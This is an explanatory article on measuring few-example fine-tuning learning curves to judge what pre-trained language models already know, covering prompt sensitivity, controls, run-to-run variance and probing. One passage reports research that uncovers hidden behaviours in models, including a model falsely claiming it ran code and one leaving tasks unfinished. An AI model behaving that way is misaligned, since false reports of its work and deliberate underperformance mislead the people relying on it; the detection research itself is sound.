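# Training on a few examples as a test of what a pre-trained AI model already knows

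## What does training on a few examples test?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and developers build one in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, they feed the model an immense body of text, sometimes with pictures or audio, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) when its predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The pre-trained model has a broad range of information and skills, but it comes with no list of what it has learned. In a later and much smaller stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of one particular task, such as reading radiological images.

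Developers usually fine-tune a model to make it better at something, but researchers also use fine-tuning as a test. They train a pre-trained model on a small number of new examples, record how much its score rises, and repeat with more examples. Because labelled examples cost money, developers can use the results to estimate how many a new task will need. A more contested use of the results is as evidence of what the model learned in pre-training. If a model picks up a task after very few examples, pre-training may already have given it most of what the task needs.

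The test starts with a probe dataset, a set of examples that test one skill or body of knowledge. If the skill is comparing ages, an example might be a sentence about a 21-year-old and a 35-year-old with one word missing, which the model has to fill in with "older" or "younger". The researcher splits the dataset into a training part and a test part. The zero-shot score is the pre-trained model's score on the test part before any training on the task. The researcher then draws k training examples at random, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on them, and scores that copy on the same test part. The learning curve plots the score against k. A model that reaches a given score with fewer examples has higher sample efficiency.

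Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define a learning curve as the expected performance at each training-set size, averaged over all the training sets of that size that could be drawn at random. In practice this means averaging over several draws, because the result from a single draw can be far from typical. The paper traces the idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted the repetitions he needed to memorise strings of meaningless syllables. Ebbinghaus tested himself on the same syllables he had studied, whereas the machine-learning version plots performance on examples outside the training set, so rote memory is not enough. Many people also use "learning curve" for a plot of performance against training steps within a single run, which is a training-time curve.

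### The two ends of the curve

Measuring only the zero-shot score, or only the score after training on thousands of examples, takes less work than measuring the curve between them, but either score can be misleading about what the pre-trained model already knows.

A high zero-shot score is fairly good evidence of a skill, but a low one is hard to interpret, because the wording of the question or the form of the answer may have caused the failure. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. The model's score rose from 48.9% to 69.3% when only the wording of the instruction changed. The score of a larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, varied more when the prompt (the text given to the model) also contained two solved examples. Under one wording, it scored 36.6% with the examples in the running text and 89.5% with the same examples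 laid out as a chat.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a pre-trained model solved only 0.08% of a set of school mathematics problems, although 62.6% of its responses had the required format. One response repeated the question inside the answer tags, and another contained scraps of web-page code. Accuracy rose to 18.3% when the prompt included three worked examples. The model's weights were the same both times, and three examples can hardly teach arithmetic, so the model presumably already had most of the ability behind the 18.3% when it scored close to zero.

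No answer format is neutral. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured a deficit of 3.0 percentage points on common-sense questions across all twelve fine-tuned versions of the models it studied. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and allowed only a letter as the answer, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. But the letter-only format didn't work for the logic test, where it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

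At the right-hand end, fine-tuning can teach a model the task itself, so a high score may not show what the model already knew. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) invented relations that no model could have met before. They took a real relation, such as the continent a place belongs to, and replaced each continent with an arbitrary animal. The emblem of Italy, for instance, became a crab. They fine-tuned eleven models on these relations, and every model learned its training items perfectly. Fine-tuning can also raise scores on unseen items, though less easily. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) used it to raise a baseline without language-model pre-training from 49%, about chance, to 79% on age comparisons. If a pre-trained model scored 79% after the same training, that would be little evidence about its pre-training.

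### Competence and performance

Psychologists faced the zero-shot problem long before language models existed. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) explains the distinction they use, which comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. For example, infants who drop their toys may not understand gravity, or they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested infants without requiring them to use their hands, by showing them objects that floated in mid-air. The infants stared at these longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

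The same method can also strengthen the evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not start to speak, but that might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

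Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, reword the distinction between performance and competence so that it does not presuppose a human kind of knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a knowledgeable student with bad nerves performs badly despite having it. They argue that researchers who study language models watch for the error of mistaking good performance for competence, but tend to neglect the possibility that a competent model performs badly.

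A researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or check whether it gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". The second method often shows a better grasp of grammar, because the first also requires the model to judge sentences explicitly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities as evidence of competence and the replies to prompts as performance, but notes that people dispute whether this distinction is useful for AI models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of whether a model can track another person's false belief, since a pre-trained model may fail to reply in the required form but still show competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

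Giving a model a few examples is another way to reduce these extra demands. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study of deeply nested sentences in which people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When a later researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

The comparison with infants is limited because fine-tuning changes the weights being tested, whereas seeing a floating object does not teach an infant about gravity. Each training example shows the model what sort of answer counts, but it also teaches a little of the skill. Small k is of interest because of the hope that a few examples are enough to show what sort of answer counts but too few to teach the skill.

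### An invented case

Suppose models A and B take a test with two possible answers to each question, so guessing earns 50%.

| Training examples (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 90% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 90% |

The two models have similar scores zero-shot and after 4,000 examples, but not after 32 examples (the middle row). A gained all of its 40 points from 32 examples, while B gained only 5 points from 32 and needed many more examples to gain the rest. This suggests, but does not prove, that A already had the skill and only needed to learn how the test works, while B learned the skill from the training data.

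### The argument from speed

Spelled out, the reasoning about model A runs like this:

1. A model that lacks a skill needs many examples to acquire it.
2. This model needed few.
3. Nothing else explains its speed.
4. So the model had most of the skill already.

Premise 3 is necessary because premise 1 is a rule of thumb with exceptions, and premise 3 amounts to the claim that none of them applies. If premise 1 had no exceptions, the model's quick learning would be enough to show that it did not lack the skill. The word "most" in the conclusion also needs separate support, since a model might have half of a skill and learn the other half quickly.

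Likewise, B's slow start does not show that B lacked the relevant knowledge. Mehri and Schütze found that models can reliably recall some facts and still get little help from them in learning a new relation that depends on those facts.

Checking Premise 1 requires cases where researchers know from another source what a model had already learned. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measured how quickly models learned identifiers from a medical catalogue, the Human Phenotype Ontology, and found that the speed depended strongly on what the pre-trained model had partly encoded. The paper suggests that where a weak association already exists, fine-tuning may only have to strengthen it, which is easier than learning it from scratch.

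Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. A model that can do arithmetic could respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show it which kind of response the task calls for. One example would not be enough for a model that can't do arithmetic. Measurements of how little training it takes to bring out an ability a model already has are consistent with this. *Bits That Count* reports large gains from a single example, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports large gains from training as few as 10 to 100 of a model's parameters. However, both results concern models that already have the ability, and Premise 1 needs evidence that models without it learn slowly.

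Testing premise 2 requires deciding how many examples to use, over how many random draws, and what score counts as having acquired the skill. The result also depends on where the model starts. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model tends to learn the answer format early in fine-tuning, before the harder part of the task. On a two-choice test, the score of a model that at first gives no usable answers can rise steeply from 0% to 50% if the model just learns to reply "older" or "younger" at random, without comparing ages.

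Premise 3 depends on controls, which are comparison runs that remove one part of the explanation, for instance by using a model without pre-training. Finding the same ability in the model with another method, before any fine-tuning, would also support the conclusion.

### What else could make a curve steep

A model may learn a task quickly because it already knows the task, because it learns almost any new task quickly, or because the task is so easy that any decent model would learn it from 32 examples. A task can be easy because the skill is simple or because the dataset contains a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answers without the skill. For example, if the first person in every age sentence were under 30 exactly when "younger" was correct, a model could score perfectly without comparing ages.

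When a model learns a task from a few examples, one learning curve cannot show whether the model is good at learning in general, the task is easy, or pre-training covered it well. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a single model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped after 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly moved until some threshold and then climbed. Even tasks with similar zero-shot scores could have very different curves. Because the model was the same throughout, its general ability to learn cannot explain these differences. The tasks it learned quickly may have been easier, or pre-training may have covered them better, and the curves are consistent with both explanations.

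In the invented case, 32 examples were not enough for B, which suggests that the task was not easy. But A may still simply be the better learner. To test this, a researcher would train A on a second task that it cannot already know and see whether 32 examples are enough there too.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, make both comparisons. They look for hidden behaviours, which a model shows only in circumstances that a tester would be unlikely to try. They also measure speed differently. They keep the training set fixed, let training alter only a fraction of the parameters, and record how strongly the behaviour shows after 100 steps. In one experiment, they made five models, each with a different hidden behaviour, and trained every model on examples of every behaviour while updating 5% of the parameters.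 Four of the five learned their own behaviour almost as fully as they did under unrestricted training, but did not learn the other behaviours as fully. Easy datasets or fast-learning models alone should not produce this pattern, because an easy dataset should be easy for all five models and a fast learner should be fast on all five datasets. The fifth model, whose hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own behaviour.

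Kane and colleagues also checked their conclusion against an earlier search through large numbers of prompts. That search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that led it to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When they fine-tuned Qwen on each behaviour using only 5% of the trainable parameters, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, and the other two behaviours reached 0%. When they used all of those parameters, the results no longer distinguished the behaviours, much as models A and B look the same at k = 4,000.

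## How is a few-example learning curve measured?

The basic procedure is to fine-tune fresh copies of a pre-trained model on training sets of different sizes and score them all on the same test part. To get a curve that others can rely on, a researcher should take these steps as well:

1. Choose a skill that questions with undisputed answers can test.
2. Make sure that the training and test parts have no objects, facts or sentence templates in common.
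3. Double the size of the training set each time, for example from 32 to 64, 128 and so on up to 4,096 examples.
4. Repeat every size with new draws of examples and new random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices within a training run, such as the order of the examples.
5. Plot the spread of the scores at each size as well as the average.

The training set sizes double because each extra example usually helps less than the one before, so evenly spaced sizes would put most of the runs where the curve is almost flat. Each run must start from a fresh copy of the model, because a model that trains on 32 examples and then goes on to 64 gets more practice on the first 32 than on the rest.

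Step 2 stops a model from scoring well by remembering its training answers. Talmor and colleagues, for example, trained models to compare ages between 43 and 120 and tested them on ages between 15 and 38. For comparisons of size, they trained on animals and tested on other objects. But all their age questions used the same sentence template. RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, answered 98% of these questions correctly without any training on the task. When the researchers put typical ages into a sentence about years of birth, where the larger number belongs to the younger person, its accuracy fell to 12%. The model seems to have compared the numbers and ignored the rest of the sentence, which the researchers could not have discovered with only one template.

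### Which weights to train

The researcher also has to decide how much of the model to train. At one extreme, the researcher freezes the model's weights and trains only a small classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each input. At the other extreme, the researcher trains all the weights. Low-rank adapters fall in between. They freeze the original weights but add a trainable correction to some of the model's weight matrices (the tables that hold the weights). Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few numbers to learn. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 correction to it has only 65,536.

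If training changes only a small classifier, a fast rise in accuracy is easier to credit to pre-training. A slow rise is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the classifier can't use. For most of their tasks, Talmor and colleagues froze the representations and trained a small output network. When they trained only the last layer of that network, RoBERTa-Large still reached 100% on the task about ages, but the best accuracy of one version of BERT, an older language model from Google, fell from 100% to 85%.

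The choice of which layers to train can also change the shape of the curve. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained a pre-trained image network to sort photographs into 100 categories. With 400 photographs per category, the error was 32.4% when they trained only the final layer and 18.9% when they trained the whole network. With 25 per category, the errors estimated from their fitted curves were about 46% and 43%. So training the whole network helped mainly when there was plenty of data.

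In a footnote to *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) note that training more parameters generally requires more data for stable results. Their main finding is that the scores of small classifiers help predict a model's accuracy after full fine-tuning. Across 25 models, predictions based on just three classifiers' scores had errors about 40% to 80% smaller than predictions based on random numbers. However, they chose the best three by searching through the possible combinations, and with only 25 models, some of that advantage may be luck.

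### Putting the examples in the prompt

Instead of training on the k examples, a researcher can put them in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. This is easier to set up and leaves the weights unchanged. Models can still learn new material from a prompt, so the result is not a pure measure of what the model already knew.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on artificial languages, whose "sentences" are strings of symbols that follow invented grammar rules. They gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 example strings, doubling the number each time, with three random draws at each size. The score was the probability that a model rated a valid string as more likely than one with a single error, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

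Scores rose as the researchers added examples to the prompt. Since the grammars were new, the models must have been learning from the prompt. With up to 32 examples, the most that every model could fit, average scores for model families ranged widely, from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen 2.5. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting for most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. Using symbols that are rare in pre-training data also lowered scores more for prompting than for fine-tuning, even though the grammar was the same. A poor curve from prompts may therefore reflect unfamiliar symbols, or a model that makes poor use of long prompts.

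Prompting worked better than fine-tuning in an earlier comparison. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about fictional celebrities. The training sentences put the name before the description, and the test asked for the name given the description. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always chose names that had been the answers in training. When the model was instead given the whole dataset in its prompt, it was almost perfect.

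The two results conflict less than they seem to because the tests differed. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better when the test strings came from the same language as the training strings, whereas Lampinen and colleagues tested models on conclusions that the training sentences implied but did not state. When Ghosh and colleagues tested their models on languages with altered grammar rules, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

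Lampinen and colleagues also plotted scores against k, for a task that applies an invented procedure to transform mathematical expressions. Prompting generally scored higher than fine-tuning at small k but hardly improved with more examples, while fine-tuning improved steadily. They averaged the prompting results over 3,000 samples but had only three training sets at each size for fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning curve is much less certain. Still, a researcher who used only prompts would have concluded that extra examples barely help with this task.

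### Runs that differ only by chance

With little data, chance can decide whether fine-tuning works at all. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks. Within each task, they changed only two random seeds. One set the order of the training examples, and the other set the starting values of a new output layer, which held 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights.

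The two seeds mattered about equally. The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 percentage points on a task with about 2,500 training examples, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.28 points on a task with 67,000 examples. The best of the 625 runs on the smaller task scored 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model, so publishing only the best run could have made an unchanged model look 7 points better. Some runs on the smaller datasets ended up no better than always giving the most common answer. The scores then form two clusters, and the average may describe neither, so it's better to plot every run.

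In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found that the main problem behind failed runs on small datasets was too little training, rather than the small size of the datasets. They cut three datasets down to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned BERT on each with 25 random seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, many runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, no runs failed on two of the datasets and one failed on the third. Accuracy was still lower than with the full data.

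In the failed runs that Mosbach and colleagues examined, the model had not learned its training examples, so a researcher can spot such a run from its training loss alone. They traced these failures to updates that almost vanished in the lower layers of the network. They recommend training for longer with a lower learning rate (which sets the size of each change to the weights), or restoring bias correction. The original BERT recipe left out this step, which keeps the first changes small. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also found that bias correction and longer training matter. Neither remedy removes all the variation, since runs that fit the training data equally well can still get different test scores.

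Newer models avoid one of these sources of chance because they can answer in words with their existing output layer, so they don't need a new layer with random starting values. The choice and order of the examples still vary. All 18 models in the study by Ghosh and colleagues eventually learned the artificial language almost perfectly, which is encouraging, but three draws per size give only a rough idea of the spread. Those models have at most 13 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

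Small training sets need the most repeated runs, because part of the variation between runs comes from which examples the researcher happens to draw, and that part shrinks as the training set grows. Hoiem and colleagues therefore trained 16 networks on 25 photographs per category but only one on 400 per category.

### Examples and training steps

The experiment with 1,000 examples also shows how easy it is to confuse a learning curve with a training-time curve. A step is one update of the weights after a batch of examples, often 16. With batches of that size and three passes through the data, 32 examples give 6 steps and 1,000 give about 190. If the score at k = 32 is low, the model may have had too few examples, or enough examples but too few steps.

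The opposite mistake is to read a number of examples off a training-time curve. After 100 steps with batches of 16, a model has processed 1,600 examples, but if the training set contains only 32, it has seen each of them 50 times. The two kinds of curve can differ even if every example appears only once. In the standard BERT recipe, for instance, the learning rate rises over the first 10% of the steps and then falls to zero by the end, so a model halfway through a long run hasn't had the small final updates that a shorter run would have given it. The speeds that Kane and colleagues measured after 100 steps are points on a training-time curve, so they show how few updates a behaviour needs, not how few examples.

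Stopping every model after the same number of passes may also be unfair. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, Llama 2 did best after a median of 7.5 passes and Llama 3 after a median of 37. If training had stopped after 10 passes, Llama 3 might have looked like a slow learner even with plenty of examples.

### Hidden extra examples

A researcher usually chooses when to stop training by scoring the model on labelled examples outside the training set. Perez, Kiela and Cho objected to this use of extra labelled examples in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). If someone trains a model on 32 examples but uses another 1,000 to choose the learning rate, the stopping point or the prompt wording, the result does not show what 32 examples can achieve.

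This kind of tuning is easy to overlook. Talmor and colleagues tried several wordings for each task and kept the one with the highest average zero-shot accuracy across their models, so even their zero-shot scores depended on labelled questions. In the experiment with invented mathematics, Lampinen and colleagues used extra examples to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning. This tuning helped only the fine-tuned models, which still generally did worse than prompting at small k, so it doesn't undermine the comparison.

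The objection matters a great deal to a developer who really has only 32 labelled examples, but a researcher comparing what two models already know can tolerate some extra tuning, provided both models get the same amount.

One remedy is to choose the settings using only the training set. Hoiem and colleagues trained on two thirds of each training set, used the remaining third to choose the training schedule, then trained again on the whole set. However, they chose the initial learning rate on one subset and reused it for the others. This method works less well at small k. With 32 examples, the remaining third is about 11, so a single answer changes the score by about 9 percentage points and the choice is nearly random. A researcher can instead fix the settings in advance using other tasks, or count the extra examples used to choose them as part of k.

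### The error from the test questions

Even if every training run gave the same model, the measured score would depend on which questions were in the test. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% on 500 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the score.

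Talmor and colleagues used a test of exactly this size for negation. Their baseline without language-model pre-training reached 80%. Three versions of BERT reached 81% or 82%, too close to the baseline to show a real difference. RoBERTa-Large reached 91%, and the margin of error for a test of this size can't easily explain its 11-point lead over the baseline.

Variation between runs adds to this error. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, as on the small task that Dodge and colleagues studied. The combined standard error of a single run is then √(1.8² + 6.9²) = 7.1 points. Averaging five runs reduces it to √(1.8² + 6.9²/5) = 3.6 points. Adding test questions to a single run would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave an error of 6.9 points.

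### Summarising the curve

Researchers often want to reduce the whole curve to one or two numbers, and the ranking of the models can depend on which numbers they choose. Here are two invented models, with their accuracy in percent on a test with two possible answers:

| Training examples | 62 | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
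| Model D | 50 | 50 | 55 | 65 | 80 | 95 | 100 |

The simplest summary is the score at a fixed number of examples, k. C leads by 30 points at 62 examples and D leads by 20 at 4,000, so this measure is not very informative unless the researcher has a reason for choosing that k.

Another measure is the number of examples a model needs to reach a target. For a target of 75%, C needs 62 or fewer, and D needs between 500 and 1,000. For a target of 90%, D needs between 1,000 and 2,000. C never reaches 90%, so the measure is undefined for it. If each training set tested is twice the size of the last, the number of examples needed is known only to within a factor of two.

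The maximum score is 80% for C and 100% for D, and it does not measure learning speed. It also tends to be too high, because the highest measurement is likely to include a positive random error. If a model's true score were the same at all seven sizes and each measurement had an independent error of 2 points, the maximum would be 2.7 points too high on average.

To give more credit for early success, Talmor and colleagues use a weighted average called WS. They multiply the accuracies at the seven sizes in the table by 0.23, 0.20, 0.17, 0.14, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.07 and add the results, so the three smallest sizes carry 60% of the weight. C gets a WS of 80 and D gets 63. In their test of age comparison, RoBERTa-Large and one version of BERT both reached a maximum of 100%, but RoBERTa-Large had a WS of 98 and BERT had 82. WS is related to the area under the curve and to codelength, which measures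 learning in bits.

WS mixes a model's starting accuracy with its learning speed. RoBERTa-Large scored 98% on ages before any training, so its WS of 98 reflects what it could already do, not how fast it learned. WS scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because a model that only guesses gets 50 when there are two possible answers and 20 when there are five.

Hoiem and colleagues instead fit a formula to the whole curve, a power law:

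error after n examples = α + ηn^γ

Here α is the error that would remain with unlimited data, η sets the scale of the error above α, and γ is a negative number that determines how fast that error shrinks as data is added. The individual fitted values are unreliable because different combinations can fit the same points almost equally well. For one image network, the fitted α was −5.6%, although an error rate cannot be negative.

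So they report two steadier quantities, the error at a chosen size N and the data-reliance at N. Data-reliance equals −2ηγN^γ and indicates how much the error would change with more or less data. Roughly, a quarter of the data would raise the error by the full data-reliance, and four times the data would lower it by half the data-reliance. In a made-up example, two models have almost the same error, 25.3% and 25.2%, but their data-reliance is 4.6 and 8.4. Their predicted errors are 29.9% and 33.6% with a quarter of the data, and 23.0% and 21.0% with four times the data, so the second model goes from being the worse of the two to the better.

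The power law fits worst when there are few examples. When Hoiem and colleagues left out one training-set size and predicted its error from the others, the prediction was typically off by about 0.5 percentage points at 100 photographs per category and 2.4 at 25. Below 25 the formula broke down, partly because error stops rising once the model is guessing. Even 25 photographs per category is 2,500 examples if there are 100 categories. A straight line against the logarithm of k is a simpler fit, and a measure called learning aptitude is based on it, but it also fails near chance or 100%, where scores level off. For a test that depends on the first few dozen examples, the measured scores are safer to use than any fitted curve.

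## How do experiments separate prior skill from skill learned during the test?

Fine-tuning a model to find out whether it has a skill may also teach it the skill. Freezing the pre-trained model doesn't remove this problem, because the small classifier on top of it still learns from labelled examples. Suppose the classifier learns to label words as nouns, verbs and so on with 97% accuracy. The model's representations may already sort words by grammatical role, or they may only identify each word, and the classifier may have memorised that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and proposed a way to measure how much a classifier can learn by itself.

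### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's method gives the same classifier a second task that the pre-trained model can't know anything about. The real task was to label every word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used that label wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might always get label 12 and "eat" label 31. No rule connects these labels, so a classifier can score well only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

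Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in a representation, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network did about as well as the linear classifier on parts of speech, but its score is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network can memorise so much. When they cut it to 10 hidden units, it still scored 97.2% on parts of speech but only 80.6% on random labels.

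Smaller training sets also raised selectivity for parts of speech. A classifier can't have memorised labels for words missing from its training set, though it can still apply a general rule to them. This is a reason to look at the start of a learning curve, where the classifier has had few examples to memorise. Cutting the training set did not work as well when the classifier had to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically, because it considerably lowered the score on the real task.

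A more obvious control is a network without pre-training. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's basic word vectors but replaced the layers above them with untrained ones. The linear classifier scored 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so pre-training those layers barely improved accuracy. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, so the classifier probably relied more on recognising words when it used the untrained network. Earlier work that Hewitt and Liang describe had also found similar scores with and without pre-training, but the pre-trained models did clearly better when the training set was smaller.

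Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based method of reading out information could learn random part-of-speech labels with 74.5% accuracy, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a score on random labels reflects only the classifier. The ELMo results support this doubt. The same linear classifier scored 71.2% on random labels using ELMo's first layer and 65.2% using the second, so the control score also depends on how easily a word's identity can be read from the representation.

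### The oLMpics experiments

Talmor and colleagues built similar controls into their learning curves. Their eight tasks test different kinds of simple reasoning, and they ran all of them on five versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These are the results for RoBERTa-Large, in percent, except that the last column is in percentage points:

| Task | Example | Guessing | Zero-shot | Highest score | Baseline's highest | Loss without language |
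|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | Is a 21-year-old older or younger than a 35-year-old? | 50 | 98 | 100 | 79 | 51 |
| Sizes | Is an airplane larger or smaller than a house? | 50 | 84 | 91 | 74 | 26 |
| Negation | Was it "not" hot or "really" hot, if it was really cold? | 50 | 75 | 91 | 80 | 21 |
| Always or never | How often does a chicken have horns? | 20 | 14 | 55 | 56 | 5 |
| Two properties | What is usually at hand and used for writing? | 33 | – | 87 | 49 | 4 |
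| Shared category | What are a ferry and a floatplane both a type of? | 33 | 45 | 56 | 47 | 3 |
| Two facts | When did the band where John Lennon played first form? | 33 | – | 50 | 54 | 2 |
| Three ages | Who is oldest, a 23-, a 38- or a 31-year-old? | 33 | 29 | 49 | 48 | 2 |

For most tasks, the training sets ranged from 62 to 4,000 examples. In the "two properties" and "two facts" tasks, answers could be longer than one word, so Talmor and colleagues added a new output network and trained the whole model instead of freezing the representations. These two tasks therefore have no zero-shot score.

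The first control is a baseline without language-model pre-training. For most tasks, it replaces the model's representations with GloVe vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of the rest of the sentence. GloVe vectors also come from large amounts of text, so the baseline has some prior knowledge of words, but it lacks what a language model learns about words in context.

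The second control removes the language. The model gets only the parts of the question needed to compute the answer, such as 24 and 55 with a blank between them, and has to answer "blah" instead of "older" and "ya" instead of "younger". If a model learns just as well from this input, it is probably learning the task from the training examples, with little help from its knowledge of English. The last column of the table gives the loss averaged across the learning curve, with the same weights as WS.

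The third control keeps the sentence but replaces a few key words with nonsense. In the age task, "than" might become "blah" and "age" might become "da". This test is more targeted than the second control, which removes nearly the whole sentence and the normal answer words together.

RoBERTa-Large passes all these tests on ages. It scores 98% before any training. Without language, it stays at chance even though the two numbers are still there, and replacing the key words with nonsense words lowers its score by 31 points. One version of BERT also reached 100% on the full sentences, but it lost only 15 points without language and 13 with nonsense words. It seems to have learned much of the task from the numbers during training, which would not be clear from its final score alone.

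The task about "always" and "never" gives the opposite result. The model has to complete statements such as "a chicken ___ has horns" with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". Talmor and colleagues collected the correct answers from crowdworkers and used up to 1,000 examples for training. RoBERTa-Large rose from 14% to 55%, which looks like substantial progress. But the baseline reached 56%, and its curve was above RoBERTa-Large's throughout. Nonsense words cost RoBERTa-Large only 3 points. Pre-training apparently contributed little here that the GloVe vectors did not already supply. The model with the highest score, a version of BERT that reached 57%, almost never chose "rarely" or "often", and it answered "sometimes" to every question about whether a dish with one food contains another. (The paper's closing summary lists this task among RoBERTa-Large's successes, which its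 own results contradict.)

The controls sometimes give conflicting results. On "two properties", RoBERTa-Large reached 87% and the baseline only 49%, which suggests that pre-training helped a lot. Yet removing the language lowered RoBERTa-Large's score by just 4 points, probably because "at hand", "writing" and "pen" are enough to find the answer without the words that connect them. A small drop without language therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the relevant knowledge, because the remaining words may carry it. Talmor and colleagues concluded that they couldn't clearly tell whether the models had this ability before fine-tuning.

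### A good curve for a narrow skill

Even a model that passes every control may have a much narrower skill than the name of the task suggests. The learning curves for ages used test questions with ages from 15 to 38. RoBERTa-Large compares ages almost perfectly between 15 and 105 but fails outside that range. It can also compare people by year of birth, with 76% accuracy for years between 1920 and 2000. But when Talmor and colleagues put years like these into the sentence about ages, the model always answered "older", and it also went wrong when they put ages into the sentence about years.

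The skill didn't carry over to comparing the ages of three people either. When asked who was oldest, RoBERTa-Large started below chance, and its highest score was one point above the baseline's. Its knowledge of sizes was good overall but had similar gaps, as it rated a table, a house and a city as larger than the sun.

The controls support the claim that pre-training gave RoBERTa-Large something useful for comparing ages, but they do not show that it can compare numbers in general. A learning curve can reveal such limits only if the test set includes cases beyond the familiar range, and a test set that stops at age 38 has none.

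### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used a small amount of training to find out why models fail. They were interested in challenge datasets, which alter the examples in a standard dataset so that models do much worse on them although people do not. A model may fail such a challenge because it can't handle that kind of example, or because its training data never included any. Liu and colleagues took models that had already learned the standard dataset, trained them further on a few challenge examples, and tested them again on both datasets. They distinguish three outcomes:

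1. The model now does well on the challenge and still does well on the original test. The original training data probably had a gap.
2. Neither score changes much. The model probably has a weakness that a few examples can't fix.
3. The score on the original test falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. The two datasets probably conflict, for instance because the challenge data has a quirk that the model can exploit.

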